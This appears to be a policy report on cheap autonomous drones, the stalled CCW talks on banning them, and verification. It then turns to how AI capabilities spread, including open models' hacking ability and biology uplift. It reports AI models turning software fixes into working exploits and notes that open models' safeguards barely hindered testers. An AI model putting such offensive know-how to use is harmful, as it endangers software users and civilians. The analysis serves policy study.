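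Navigation without satellites may not need scarce parts either. Ukrainian intelligence found an American sensor in the Geran-4 that helps it navigate by itself (Katola, 2026, *Ukraine finds US-made navigation sensor inside Russia’s new jet-powered drone*). InternetUA's *Американський слід у російських реактивних дронах* (2026), summarising a study by the Ukrainian military site Militarnyi, describes another Geran-4 that corrected its course by comparing the ground below with stored images. At least 80 of the 105 parts analysts identified in its flight computer were American. Someone had scraped the markings off many of the processors, presumably to hide the supply route, which suggests tracing causes some trouble for Russia or its suppliers.

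### Can a software company refuse?

Companies can also refuse to supply software. Anthropic, an American AI company, sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one in September 2026, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

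A refusal like this affects software that runs on the supplier's own servers most, because the supplier can cut off access. Large language models such as Claude usually run this way. Armed forces might use them to analyse intelligence or plan attacks, so a refusal could slow work in a battle network, at least until another supplier took over.

Guidance software, by contrast, is a small program on the drone itself. It has to work without a connection, so the developer cannot switch it off remotely once someone has a copy. Developers also don't need a leading AI company's model to write it, because they can start from free image-recognition software and train it on pictures of vehicles.

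Denying weapons developers help from AI models could still make guidance software slower and more expensive to develop, since programmers increasingly use these models to write code. But even if that added $5 million to the cost of the software, a country building 500,000 drones would pay only $10 more for each, and a group that copied the software would pay nothing extra.

Refusing to provide updates or training data would probably matter more. Defenders adapt, so without either, a buyer's program could work less well every month.

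Armies have good reason to avoid depending on a supplier for their software. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the appeals court majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. A military that takes this view will prefer software it can run, change and retrain itself, and the supplier will then have little it can withhold.

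## Does a low price make autonomous weapons harder to ban?

A low price makes a ban on autonomous weapons harder to enforce, but it is probably not the main reason governments have failed to agree on one. Most states gave up anti-personnel mines, which cost a few dollars each, while navies soon broke the rules on submarines, which cost millions. Military value seems to matter more, and so does the difficulty of telling a forbidden drone from a permitted one when only their software differs. A low price makes both obstacles greater. There is little experience with weapons that choose their own targets, so most of the evidence comes from older weapons and from drones that people aim.

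### Where the talks stand

On 21 November 2026 the 128 parties to the CCW told their group of experts to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons in 2027 and 2028. According to JURIST, a legal news site, the parties put off deciding whether the instrument will be legally binding until the drafting is finished.

Many governments had wanted much more. In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of treaty negotiations in 2027 (Løvold 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). At the November conference, a clear majority at first backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028.

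Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how that proposal was weakened. By two o'clock on the last night, the draft still required the experts to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions", but no longer required it to be binding. Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and both were gone by half past three. Løvold favours a treaty, but JURIST reports the same outcome and also attributes it to American and Russian opposition.

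The Swiss ambassador who presided called the result a "significant step forward", but ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. The step was small, since the experts' task has only changed from formulating "elements of an instrument" to writing the instrument itself, and any one party can still block it.

### What the draft would prohibit

The experts worked for more than two years on a draft that their chair kept revising. The December 2025 version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), has three main prohibitions: using an autonomous weapon that is inherently indiscriminate or causes unnecessary suffering, using one whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires, and using one to attack civilians.

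These mostly repeat existing law. The restrictions would change more, though the draft only says that states "should" follow them:

- limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks a weapon can make alone
- stop the weapon from significantly changing its own mission without a person's involvement
- make sure someone can switch it off in time, or that it disables itself
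- use it only against military objects.

States would also review and test their own weapons and investigate their own incidents. The draft has no inspections.

The final report that the experts adopted in September 2026 left out several safeguards from the earlier text. According to a Washington Post account summarised in Tan (2026), *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, American and Russian diplomats, each side with about ten lawyers, rewrote the text in private on the last day. They removed requirements that the weapons work predictably and reliably, that users consider ethics, and that a person review targets identified by AI before a strike. A few days later, Austria's delegate similarly complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, machine-made transcript).

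An earlier deletion matters more for cheap weapons. Under the December draft, states were not to make, acquire, stockpile or transfer autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully. The chair removed the equivalent paragraph on 3 September. United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), another machine-made transcript, records that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might have weakened existing obligations. Austria and Brazil regretted the loss, and Armenia wanted the text to address the risk of weapons ending up with someone other than the intended buyer. Without such a paragraph, the draft mainly governs how armies use autonomous weapons and does little about their spread.

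### Who wants a treaty and who does not

At the UN General Assembly, 156 states backed a 2025 resolution urging the CCW to finish its draft "with a view to future negotiation", according to Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition of campaign groups. By August 2026 more than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate from that draft. In November the coalition counted 98 states in its *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. JURIST describes the 98 as "supporting or open to" a binding instrument, so some may be less committed than the title implies.

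Russia's delegate told the September meeting that existing law fully covers these weapons and that there were no "convincing arguments" for new restrictions. He added that autonomous weapons have big advantages and could reduce harm in war, and that each state should decide how people control them. In a 2024 working paper, Russia argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests.

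The United States has given somewhat different reasons. A State Department spokesman told Breaking Defense (2023) that it was "not the right time" to negotiate a treaty because states still disagreed about basic questions. Breaking Defense took the underlying worry to be that a treaty would hold back useful, even life-saving, technology in the countries that obeyed it. Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* reports that in March 2026 American diplomats again resisted fixed standards for human control that could constrain military operations. In November they preferred voluntary norms.

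Existing law already forbids indiscriminate attacks, but it does not specify how predictable a weapon must be or how long it may search for targets on its own, so the claim that it is enough is partly right. If the two governments thought the law already required predictable and reliable weapons, they would have lost little by leaving those words in. Tan notes that the Pentagon's 2023 directive has provisions similar to some of the deleted ones. The United States may therefore object more to outside commitments than to the safeguards themselves, although the Pentagon is revising the directive and may want to relax it.

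None of these reasons depends on price. Both governments could make the same arguments about an autonomous aircraft that cost $20 million.

### Separating price from software

A low price and software cause different problems for a ban, and cheap drones pose both. The table compares these drones with a cheap weapon without software and an expensive weapon with it.

| Problem | Simple mine | Large autonomous aircraft | Cheap autonomous drone |
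|---|---|---|---|
| Many states can make or buy it | Yes | No | Yes |
| A small factory can make it in secret | Yes | No | Yes |
| An update can turn a permitted weapon into a forbidden one | No | Yes | Yes |
| A violator could field 100,000 within days | Only from a hidden stock | No | Yes, by updating permitted drones |

A low price lets more countries build autonomous weapons, which makes it harder to get all of them to join a ban. Suppose a ban needs every state that could build the weapon, and each independently has a 95 per cent chance of joining. The chance that all join is 77 per cent with five such states, but 6 per cent with 54, the number that now own large armed drones. However, a ban needs every state only if its members would be unsafe without the weapon while others kept it. Most countries joined the treaty banning anti-personnel mines even though the United States, Russia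 and China never did.

Cheap weapons are also easier to hide. A secret stock of 100,000 drones at $450 each would cost $45 million, about the price of 30 JASSM-ER cruise missiles, and a defence ministry could conceal that in its budget. Suppose inspectors visited 25 of Ukraine's 500 or so FPV makers at random each year. If one maker were cheating, they would have a 5 per cent chance of visiting it that year. If ten were cheating, the chance of visiting at least one would be about 40 per cent. Inspections are better at deterring large violations than small ones, and small violations matter less in a war between armies that use 200,000 drones a month.

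Even inspectors who reached the right factory might not recognise a violation, because a drone with terminal guidance may need little more than new software to search for its own targets. An army that had obeyed the ban for years could install that software across its whole fleet within days.

Low prices and software together make this sudden violation worse than either would alone. Ukraine makes about 100,000 piloted FPV drones every five or six days, and armies can afford such numbers only because the drones are cheap. Software could then make them autonomous. An air force with 50 autonomous jets could also install forbidden software overnight, but the violation would be limited to those 50 jets.

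A ban on autonomous weapons would be easy to obey, because an army could delete or withhold some software and keep its drones. A state giving up mines, by contrast, has to destroy them and find another way to protect its border. But the ban on autonomous weapons would also be easy to break, since the army could install the software on the drones it kept.

### Why inspections can reveal too much

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) explains why rivals often keep arming even though both would save money by stopping. Each side needs to see enough of the other's forces to be confident that there is no cheating, but inspections can also reveal where those forces are weak or how to attack them. An agreement is possible only if detecting cheating takes less access than would endanger the inspected state. Coe and Vaynman find this conflict in the inspections of Iraq after the 1991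 Gulf War, the arms competition between the world wars, and the Cold War.

To learn whether a drone can choose its own targets, inspectors would have to examine its software or test it against many kinds of target. Doing so would also show them what the drone fails to recognise. An enemy who knew that the software missed trucks under a certain kind of netting could hide its trucks under that netting.

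Cheap drones also change quickly, so inspectors would have to check them often. If 500 makers each released a new version every 45 days, the pace described earlier, they would produce about 4,000 versions a year. Each inspection would reveal secrets, and its findings would be out of date within weeks.

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) applies similar reasoning to dual-use technology. It argues that agreement is hardest when outsiders can't easily distinguish military from civilian uses and the technology is deeply integrated into the military and the civilian economy. Inspectors need more access to catch a violation if the uses look alike, and if the technology is deeply integrated, that access exposes more secrets, including those of companies that have nothing to do with weapons.

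The parts and image-recognition software in small drones fall into this worst group. To enforce a ban, inspectors would have to tell permitted military drones from forbidden ones, which would be just as hard. The huge civilian market for drone parts makes them both cheap and hard to inspect, which suggests why cheap weapons are often hard to ban. Mines are cheap too, but they have no civilian use, so any mine that inspectors found in a warehouse would be suspicious.

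### What earlier bans suggest

In the four precedents below, bans on cheap weapons did not fail more often than bans on expensive ones, which suggests that price is not the main obstacle to a ban.

| Weapon or practice | Price | Military value when banned | Can outsiders detect violations? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-personnel mines, 1997 | A few dollars each | Moderate for most armies, high on some borders | Stocks are easy to hide, but use leaves mines and victims | Most states joined; five European states left after 2025 notices |
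| Blinding lasers, 1995 | No established price | Low | Hard before use; eye injuries would be evidence | No known widespread use in war |
| Chemical weapons, 1993 | Low for the agents, higher with delivery systems | Low against protected troops | Inspectors visit declared plants; use leaves chemical traces | Nearly universal, with serious violations |
| Submarine attacks on merchant ships without warning, 1936 | Millions of dollars per submarine | Very high | Sinkings are usually known | Collapsed in the Second World War |

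The ban on anti-personnel mines is the best test, because the price of mines did not fall between the year most states gave them up and the year some wanted them back. Talks in the CCW had produced only limited rules, so in October 1996 Canada invited willing governments to negotiate elsewhere. Fourteen months later, 122 states signed a treaty that bans using, making, stockpiling or transferring the mines. The treaty has no routine inspections, so members report on their own stocks, and campaigners and researchers check what they can.

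In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the treaty banning anti-personnel mines because they feared a Russian invasion. Norway also borders Russia but decided to stay, so the threat was not the only factor, but the change in it explains the departures far better than price does. Members had accepted that Russia would keep its mines as long as they thought they would not need their own.

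A ban can also work without preventing every conversion of a legal weapon into a banned one, at least if its members see little advantage in cheating. The Claymore is a mine that sprays steel balls in one direction. It is legal under the Mine Ban Treaty if a soldier sets it off by command and illegal if a victim sets it off with a tripwire. Anyone can make that change in minutes, yet the treaty still led most states to stop relying on victim-activated mines.

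The ban on blinding lasers has lasted despite a similar loophole. It forbids lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, but armies may keep lasers that measure distances or guide bombs, even though some of these lasers can damage eyes. Governments agreed to the ban before many armies depended on blinding lasers, so they gave up little.

Chemical weapons are the most encouraging case for inspectors. Many of the ingredients have civilian uses, but inspectors can take samples and check records at declared plants without learning every commercial secret. They verified the destruction of more than 70,000 tonnes of declared chemical agents. Syria still used chemical weapons after joining the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013. Investigators could find traces of sarin in soil and in victims' blood, but a drone strike leaves no comparable trace to show whether a person or a program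 chose the target.

The submarine rules failed even though submarines were expensive. They required a submarine to put a merchant ship's crew in a safe place before sinking the ship, with few exceptions. Surfacing to do this exposed the submarine to guns and aircraft, so obeying the rules made it much less useful. Germany accepted the rules in 1936 but soon broke them, and the United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

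Military value explains these four outcomes better than price does. But four cases are weak evidence, and the explanation risks being circular if a weapon is judged unimportant because states gave it up. The mine ban partly avoids this circularity because the same weapon became more attractive as the threat grew.

A low price may still matter indirectly by raising the weapons' military value, since an army can use a $500 weapon in ways it would never risk with a $5 million one. But armies could keep terminal guidance under a ban and would lose only the extra benefits of letting drones search for targets, such as needing fewer pilots. Those benefits are uncertain for now, which is a reason to negotiate before armies reorganise around them.

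### A treaty outside the CCW

Løvold concludes that governments that want binding rules will have to seek them outside the CCW. They could follow Canada's example, or ask the General Assembly, where no single state has a veto, to start negotiations. Russia calls discussion outside the CCW counterproductive, and Britain says the CCW is "uniquely suited" to the subject.

Parties to the CCW could also use Article 8 of the convention, which lets a majority of them call a conference to negotiate a new protocol (Stop Killer Robots, 2026). By August, 66 of the 128 parties had said they were ready to negotiate, one more than a majority requires. But some of them may not want to defy Russia and the United States. Opponents could also argue that any new protocol needs consensus because the CCW itself was adopted by consensus.

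A treaty without the main drone makers would restrict supply less than the mine ban did. Dozens of countries once made mines, and most of them stopped. If the treaty's members refused to sell autonomous drones but Russia and a few others kept selling them, a determined buyer would still have a choice of sellers. A low price adds to this problem by increasing the number of possible sellers outside the treaty.

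Such a treaty could still influence governments that stayed out. The United States never joined the mine ban but used almost no anti-personnel mines for three decades after 1991. It is hard to predict whether autonomous weapons would acquire the same stigma. Mines became notorious because they kept killing farmers and children for years after wars ended, while the victims of an autonomous drone may look no different from those of a piloted one.

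Non-binding agreements are not an easy substitute for a treaty. More than 60 countries signed a statement on military AI at a 2024 summit in Seoul, but only 35 of 85 participants signed the next one, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. Blanchard argues in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* that governments should stop treating the decision as a choice between a UN treaty and nothing. That is sensible. A group of states could adopt common rules for testing or exports now and still seek a treaty, although those rules would bind only the states that wanted them.

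### Limits on use

Rules on use would let an army own any number of drones, so nobody would have to attempt the hopeless task of counting them. The army would have to limit each drone's search area, search time and targets. The December draft mainly takes this approach.

An army could apply the limits even if it used cheap weapons in huge numbers. Suppose an officer spent ten minutes setting and checking the limits for each launch. At 200,000 launches a month, this would take about 33,000 hours, or about 210 officers working 160 hours each. Flying that many drones by hand takes tens of thousands of people, so the army could follow the limits and still save most of that labour.

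Enforcement is much weaker. The submarine rules show that states can quickly abandon a limit on use if breaking it brings a large advantage. The 1925 ban on using chemical weapons was more successful in the Second World War, partly because each side feared retaliation. That fear deters poorly if neither side can tell when the other has cheated. If a drone destroys a truck outside its permitted area, the wreckage may not show whether the drone lacked the limit, its navigation failed or a pilot chose the truck.

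Limits on use would mainly restrain armies that already want to follow the law. They would still be useful, because even these armies need instructions for designers and commanders. The limits would hardly affect an armed group that copied the software, and a rule about possession might have little effect on it either.

### A ban on targeting people

The ICRC wants a specific ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes to prohibit any autonomous weapon that is "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons" or whose target profile represents a person. The quoted phrase closely follows the definition of a mine in the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty. The draft sent to the experts in August had no such ban, and the ICRC repeated its call in December in *Machines should not make life and death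 decisions* (2026).

The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which these weapons would not risk killing civilians or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also fears that police forces, criminals and terrorists would acquire them. A ban on making such weapons could reduce the risk of a small group obtaining mass-produced ones, but a ban only on their use would leave the stocks in place.

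A ban on targeting people would leave armies free to use autonomous weapons against tanks, radars and incoming drones. That makes it easier to accept than a complete ban, but armies would still give up a lot. Soldiers make up about 30 per cent of the targets that Ukraine's specialist drone branch strikes. If small groups of infantry continue to do most of the attacking, armies will want drones that can find them.

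The ICRC would also limit autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. It gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying civilians. A weapon that still treated the bus as a target would kill civilians. The rule would be more restrictive against an armed group that travels in ordinary pickup trucks, because it would rule out most of the group's vehicles as targets.

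A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would be no easier to verify than a general ban. Free image-recognition software can already detect people, so changing one setting may be enough to make a weapon that ignores them attack them. Piloted FPV drones also attack individual soldiers, and a body or a video from the ground would rarely show whether the drone was piloted or autonomous. The ban's main advantage is that most armies do not yet depend on these weapons, because software still struggles to recognise soldiers on foot. Most armies likewise did not depend on blinding lasers when a ban on them was agreed in 1995.

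### Checking without opening the code

Some technical methods could show, without revealing how a weapon works, that a person chose its target. *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) proposes that states record the operator's command and the video for each attack, then calculate a short code, called a cryptographic hash, from the file. Any change to the file would almost certainly produce a different hash. The state would send only the hash to an international body and keep the file secret.

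If someone later questioned an attack, inspectors could ask for that file, recalculate the hash and see whether it matched. They could also check a random sample of records. If a state falsified 1 per cent of its records, inspectors who could recognise a false one would have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one in a sample of 100. If the state falsified only one in a thousand, the chance would fall to about 10 per cent.

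This partly solves Coe and Vaynman's problem, because inspectors would see records of a few old attacks instead of the current software. But a matching hash proves only that the file hasn't changed since the hash was sent, not that the file was genuine or that the state recorded every attack. A one-way drone also destroys itself, so its final video must reach the operator before impact, and jamming may prevent that. An army that complied could then be unable to prove it.

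Tamper-resistant hardware in the drone would help, but a low price directly discourages makers from including it. A security chip that cost $20 (an invented figure) would add more than 4 per cent to the price of a $450 FPV drone but less than 0.1 per cent to that of a $35,000 Shahed. Soldiers who modify their own drones could also remove the chip.

Russia is unlikely to accept such checks soon because it thinks each state should decide how to control its weapons. Willing states could start by keeping the records for their own investigations. The December draft already calls for them to investigate possible violations, and a commander who has to explain why a drone hit an ambulance will need to know what commands its operator gave it.

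## Do other dangerous AI capabilities spread the same way?

Other dangerous AI capabilities also get cheaper and reach more people, but drones are a poor guide to how fast. Cyberattack tools can spread within months because copying software costs almost nothing. AI advice on biology spreads just as easily, but anyone misusing it still has to do skilled laboratory work. The best-funded developers usually reach a new capability first, which gives defenders some warning, probably four to ten months for cyberattack.

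### Who reaches a capability first

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) models how capabilities spread as training AI gets cheaper. Training costs fall because chips do more calculations per dollar and better algorithms need fewer calculations for the same result. In the model, a developer who spends *i* dollars gets *f*ₕ(*i*) calculations, which the algorithm turns into performance, *p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)). Both functions improve over time.

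The paper's main example is image recognition. Training a program to classify a standard set of photographs with 93 per cent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. This fits the paper's separate figures for chips and algorithms. The number of calculations AI chips could do per dollar doubled about every two years, and better algorithms halved the number needed every nine months. Together, these improvements halve the cost every six and a half months, which would reduce $1,000 to about $6 in four years.

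Falling costs have two effects, which Pilz and colleagues adapted from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020). More people can afford a given capability (the access effect), and everyone gets more for the same money (the performance effect). Because the richest developers also benefit from the performance effect, they stay ahead and tend to discover dangerous capabilities first.

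Suppose training a model with a certain capability costs $100 million when the capability first appears, and the cost halves every six and a half months. A developer with $1 million could reproduce the capability after about 3.6 years, and one with $10,000 after a little over seven. Pilz and colleagues call the time before a capability reaches malicious or irresponsible people the "critical period". Governments can use this period to test models, restrict other things an attacker needs, and have the leading developers build defences with their better models.

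The leaders lose their advantage when a task has a performance ceiling. Software has read handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so spending more now hardly improves it. Terminal guidance for drones may be approaching a ceiling too. If the TFL-1 module hits as often as its maker says, a richer rival can't do much better. The module also relies on image recognition, a kind of software that became 200 times cheaper to train in four years.

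In practice most people use an AI that someone else trained, although the basic model assumes that everyone trains their own. They can pay for access to a model on the developer's servers, steal a model, or download an open-weight model, whose developer has published its parameters (the numbers that training produces). Of these routes, publication shortens the critical period most, because the developer can't withdraw a model that thousands of people have copied.

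### How fast prices fall and copies appear

AI companies charge by the token, a word or piece of a word. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) calculates that the price fell 600-fold, from $60 per million tokens for GPT-3 in June 2020 to 10 cents for Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025. That figure understates the change because the newer model is also far better. But it compares an early flagship with a cheap model, and the most expensive model in the same data costs $150 per million tokens.

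A better measure is the price of a fixed level of performance. The research organisation Epoch AI found that this price fell between ninefold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. The price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. The fastest falls were the most recent, so they may not last. Even the slowest was far faster than any in the history of guided weapons; the price of a JDAM bomb kit, for example, fell by 6 per cent in two decades.

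Estimates of how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones vary with the test. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which measures hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several of Epoch's estimates, and *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 public and private tests.

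| What the test measures | Source | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, since January 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months |
| Hacking, mid-2026 | AISI | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking, October 2026 | Epoch AI | 6 to 7 months |
| Various abilities, public tests | *How far behind are open models?* | 4 to 6 months |
| Various abilities, private tests | *How far behind are open models?* | 8 to 10 months |

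The private tests probably give the more realistic figure, because developers can train their models on public questions, deliberately or not. It is unclear whether the gap is closing. AISI's estimate for hacking was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and has since fallen, but Epoch AI's estimate for general ability has risen from about three months in October 2025 to four.

On any of these figures, a capability may be free to download within a year, even if a developer with $1 million would need more than three years to reproduce it by training. The critical period now depends mainly on a few companies' decisions to publish their models. Most users also don't need a data centre to run them. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a home graphics card matched the best models from a year or less before.

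Open models can also be much cheaper to run. On hacking tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and 28 cents for DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model released five months later. DeepSeek's model did worse on longer attacks, so the saving applies only to simpler work. The open models' safeguards barely hindered the testers.

### Why growth on both sides can help attackers first

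Cheap AI helps both attackers and defenders, but the two effects may not cancel out. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argue that when both sides invest more, attackers often gain at first and defenders gain later. In their simplest example, a wall along half a border achieves little because the attacker goes through the gap, but doubling the spending completes the wall.

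Software flaws work similarly. Suppose a program has *N* flaws, and attackers find *A* of them and defenders find *D*, searching independently. Attackers can use only the flaws that defenders missed, which leaves them *A* × (1 − *D*/*N*) on average. The table assumes 100 flaws and equal effort. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, defenders fix every flaw they find. The last column shows the results if they fix only half.

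| Flaws each side finds | Usable flaws if defenders fix all they find | Usable flaws if they fix half |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9.5 |
| 25 | 18.8 | 21.9 |
| 50 | 25 | 37.5 |
| 75 | 18.8 | 46.9 |
| 90 | 9 | 49.5 |
| 100 | 0 | 50 |

If defenders fix every flaw they find, attackers do best when each side has found half the flaws, and after that better tools for finding flaws help the defenders. If defenders fix half or less of what they find, better tools help attackers no matter how good the tools get.

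Even in the favourable case, defenders become safe only late. When each side has found 90 flaws, attackers still have nine ways in, and one may be enough. Real programs also gain new flaws as programmers add code. But both sides may use the same AI models and so find the same flaws, and Garfinkel and Dafoe show that this overlap helps the defence.

Garfinkel and Dafoe expect growing numbers of missiles to favour attackers at every scale. If defenders fire one interceptor at each missile and 80 per cent succeed, 20 missiles out of 100 get through, and 200 out of 1,000. Defenders could prevent this only by filling the sky around the target with interceptors, which would get in each other's way. Drone swarms may be different, because defending drones can hover, coordinate and attack several intruders in turn. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore think it plausible, though "far from certain", that large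 numbers of drones would eventually favour the defence.

Ukraine's interceptor drones are the closest thing to a test of Garfinkel and Dafoe's pattern. Their success against ordinary Shahed-type drones is roughly what the pattern's later, defensive stage should look like, but Russia moved on to jet-powered drones. Garfinkel and Dafoe distinguish investing more in the same contest from introducing a technology that changes the contest, and the jet engine changed it. Their pattern assumes that the weapons stay the same while the numbers grow, but in Ukraine the weapons changed too soon.

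Weapons that choose their own targets would mostly increase the number of weapons in use, so by this argument attackers would probably benefit first, especially against places with few defences.

### Cyberattack: finding flaws is faster than fixing them

In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), attackers were combining ready-made hacking software with "cheap, capable open models" or with illegally resold access to closed ones. The attacks were of familiar kinds and exploited no new weaknesses, but they were faster, cheaper and more persistent.

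This rise came after the rise in discovered flaws. In September, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates without a comparable rise in attacks. The size of the increase is uncertain because the NCSC's evidence comes from organisations that report incidents, and investigators have to judge whether AI played a part, but one would expect cheaper tools to lead to an increase.

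AI also speeds up repairs. In Martin (2026), *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, the NCSC's chief executive says that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, fixed more than a thousand flaws in a single month. But discovery seems to be happening faster than repair. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck of Anthropic's public list of flaws its AI had found. The list marked 217 as fixed, and Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to the software's maintainers.

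That means about 4 per cent of the reported flaws have been fixed, far below the half that defenders need in the example above. The comparison is a little unfair, because many of the reports may be recent and maintainers will still fix some of them. Attackers also have to rediscover a flaw before they can use it. Still, maintainers would have to fix more than ten times as many to reach half.

Publishing a software fix shows attackers where the flaw was, which endangers users who have not yet installed it. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the open model GLM-5.3 had turned fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. If that cost falls at the slowest rate Epoch AI has measured, it will be about $110 in a year. Almost anyone could then afford to attack organisations that wait weeks to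 install updates.

David Chismon, an NCSC official, argues that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. A criminal can let an AI agent make a thousand attempts and ignore the failures, whereas a hospital can hardly let one rewrite the systems that run its wards. Clem Delangue, who heads Hugging Face, which hosts open models, is more hopeful. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used an open model to help defend itself during a breach, and that Delangue thinks systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. He has a commercial interest in open models, but the example is real. However, Hugging Face is an AI company with engineers most hospitals don't have.

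Defenders may need to be ready by mid-2027 for open AI models that are better at hacking. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that two AI models had solved AISI's hardest hacking test by 1 December 2026, and that the NCSC told organisations to connect fewer systems to the internet and install updates within hours. If open models stay four to seven months behind the leading models, one could match this result between April and July 2027. AISI warns that its measurements don't predict whether open models will repeat the recent jumps, so it could take longer. But preparing defences also takes time, as Ukraine found with Russia's jet-powered drones.

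### Biology: advice is cheap, laboratory work is not

AI advice about biology is as easy to copy as hacking software, but a biological weapon also requires materials, equipment and practical skill. The best evidence on practical skill is a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, in which 153 novices worked in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks.

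A trial of this size can miss a modest effect, and because it tested novices, it is weaker evidence about people with some training. It is also better evidence about today's freely available models than about the best current ones. If open models that run at home are about a year behind the best, the novices had roughly the help that anyone can now get without a company monitoring their use.

Newer models give better advice. In September 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower of its two risk thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which covers known kinds of weapon. In November it judged that the stronger Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold, which covers novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with that judgement but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in capability before it happened. Anthropic's risk assessments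 do not establish that a novice using the new models would now succeed in the lab.

An example with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose a group succeeds only if it gets the right information, with a 50 per cent chance, and then does the laboratory work properly, with a 2 per cent chance. Its overall chance is 1 per cent, and perfect information would only double that. If AI also coached the group through the practical work and raised the second chance to 20 per cent, the overall chance would be 20 per cent. It is therefore important to track whether models get better at teaching hands-on skills, which a repeat of the trial with current models would test better than any written exam.

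Having the best model may be less useful for defence in biology. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable model may not easily find a cure for something a weaker model helped to design. They suggest controlling physical inputs instead, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA and restricting some laboratory equipment. Limits on computing power would miss some of the risk, because specialised biology models can be small. Training an early version of AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, took about a thousandth of the computation used to train GPT-3.

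### Chip controls and distillation

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, though not consistently. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) recounts that in January 2025 the government expanded the controls into a worldwide system that also covered some trained models, then announced within four months that it would scrap that system. In December 2025 it approved sales of powerful H200-class chips to selected Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue.

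The latest change tightens controls. Since 19 November 2026, a rule has required a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). Chinese developers had been renting chips abroad that they could not import.

Gupta and Reddie argue that chip controls rest on the mistaken belief that an AI system is dangerous in proportion to the computing power behind it. Their best evidence comes from drones. Ukraine's army uses models about a thousandth the size of the smallest language models, on Nvidia computers roughly one-fourteenth as powerful as an H200 data-centre chip. Someone in China has also assembled images for training software to recognise the radars and missile launchers on American and allied destroyers, and no control on data-centre chips would prevent either this or Ukraine's use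 of small models.

They are less persuasive about cyberattacks. They point out that Chinese firms trained leading models, such as DeepSeek-R1, on chips the rules allowed. But those firms might have done better with more and faster chips, and the open models that are best at hacking are large. The Business Times (2026), citing unnamed sources, reports that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to overseas computing.

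A delay like that would give defenders more warning. Suppose one developer publishes the best open model every six months, and each model is four months behind the leaders when it appears. The lag then grows to ten months before the next release, and averages seven. With yearly releases, it would average ten. The three extra months would help organisations that need time to install fixes, though other developers' releases would shorten the extra time.

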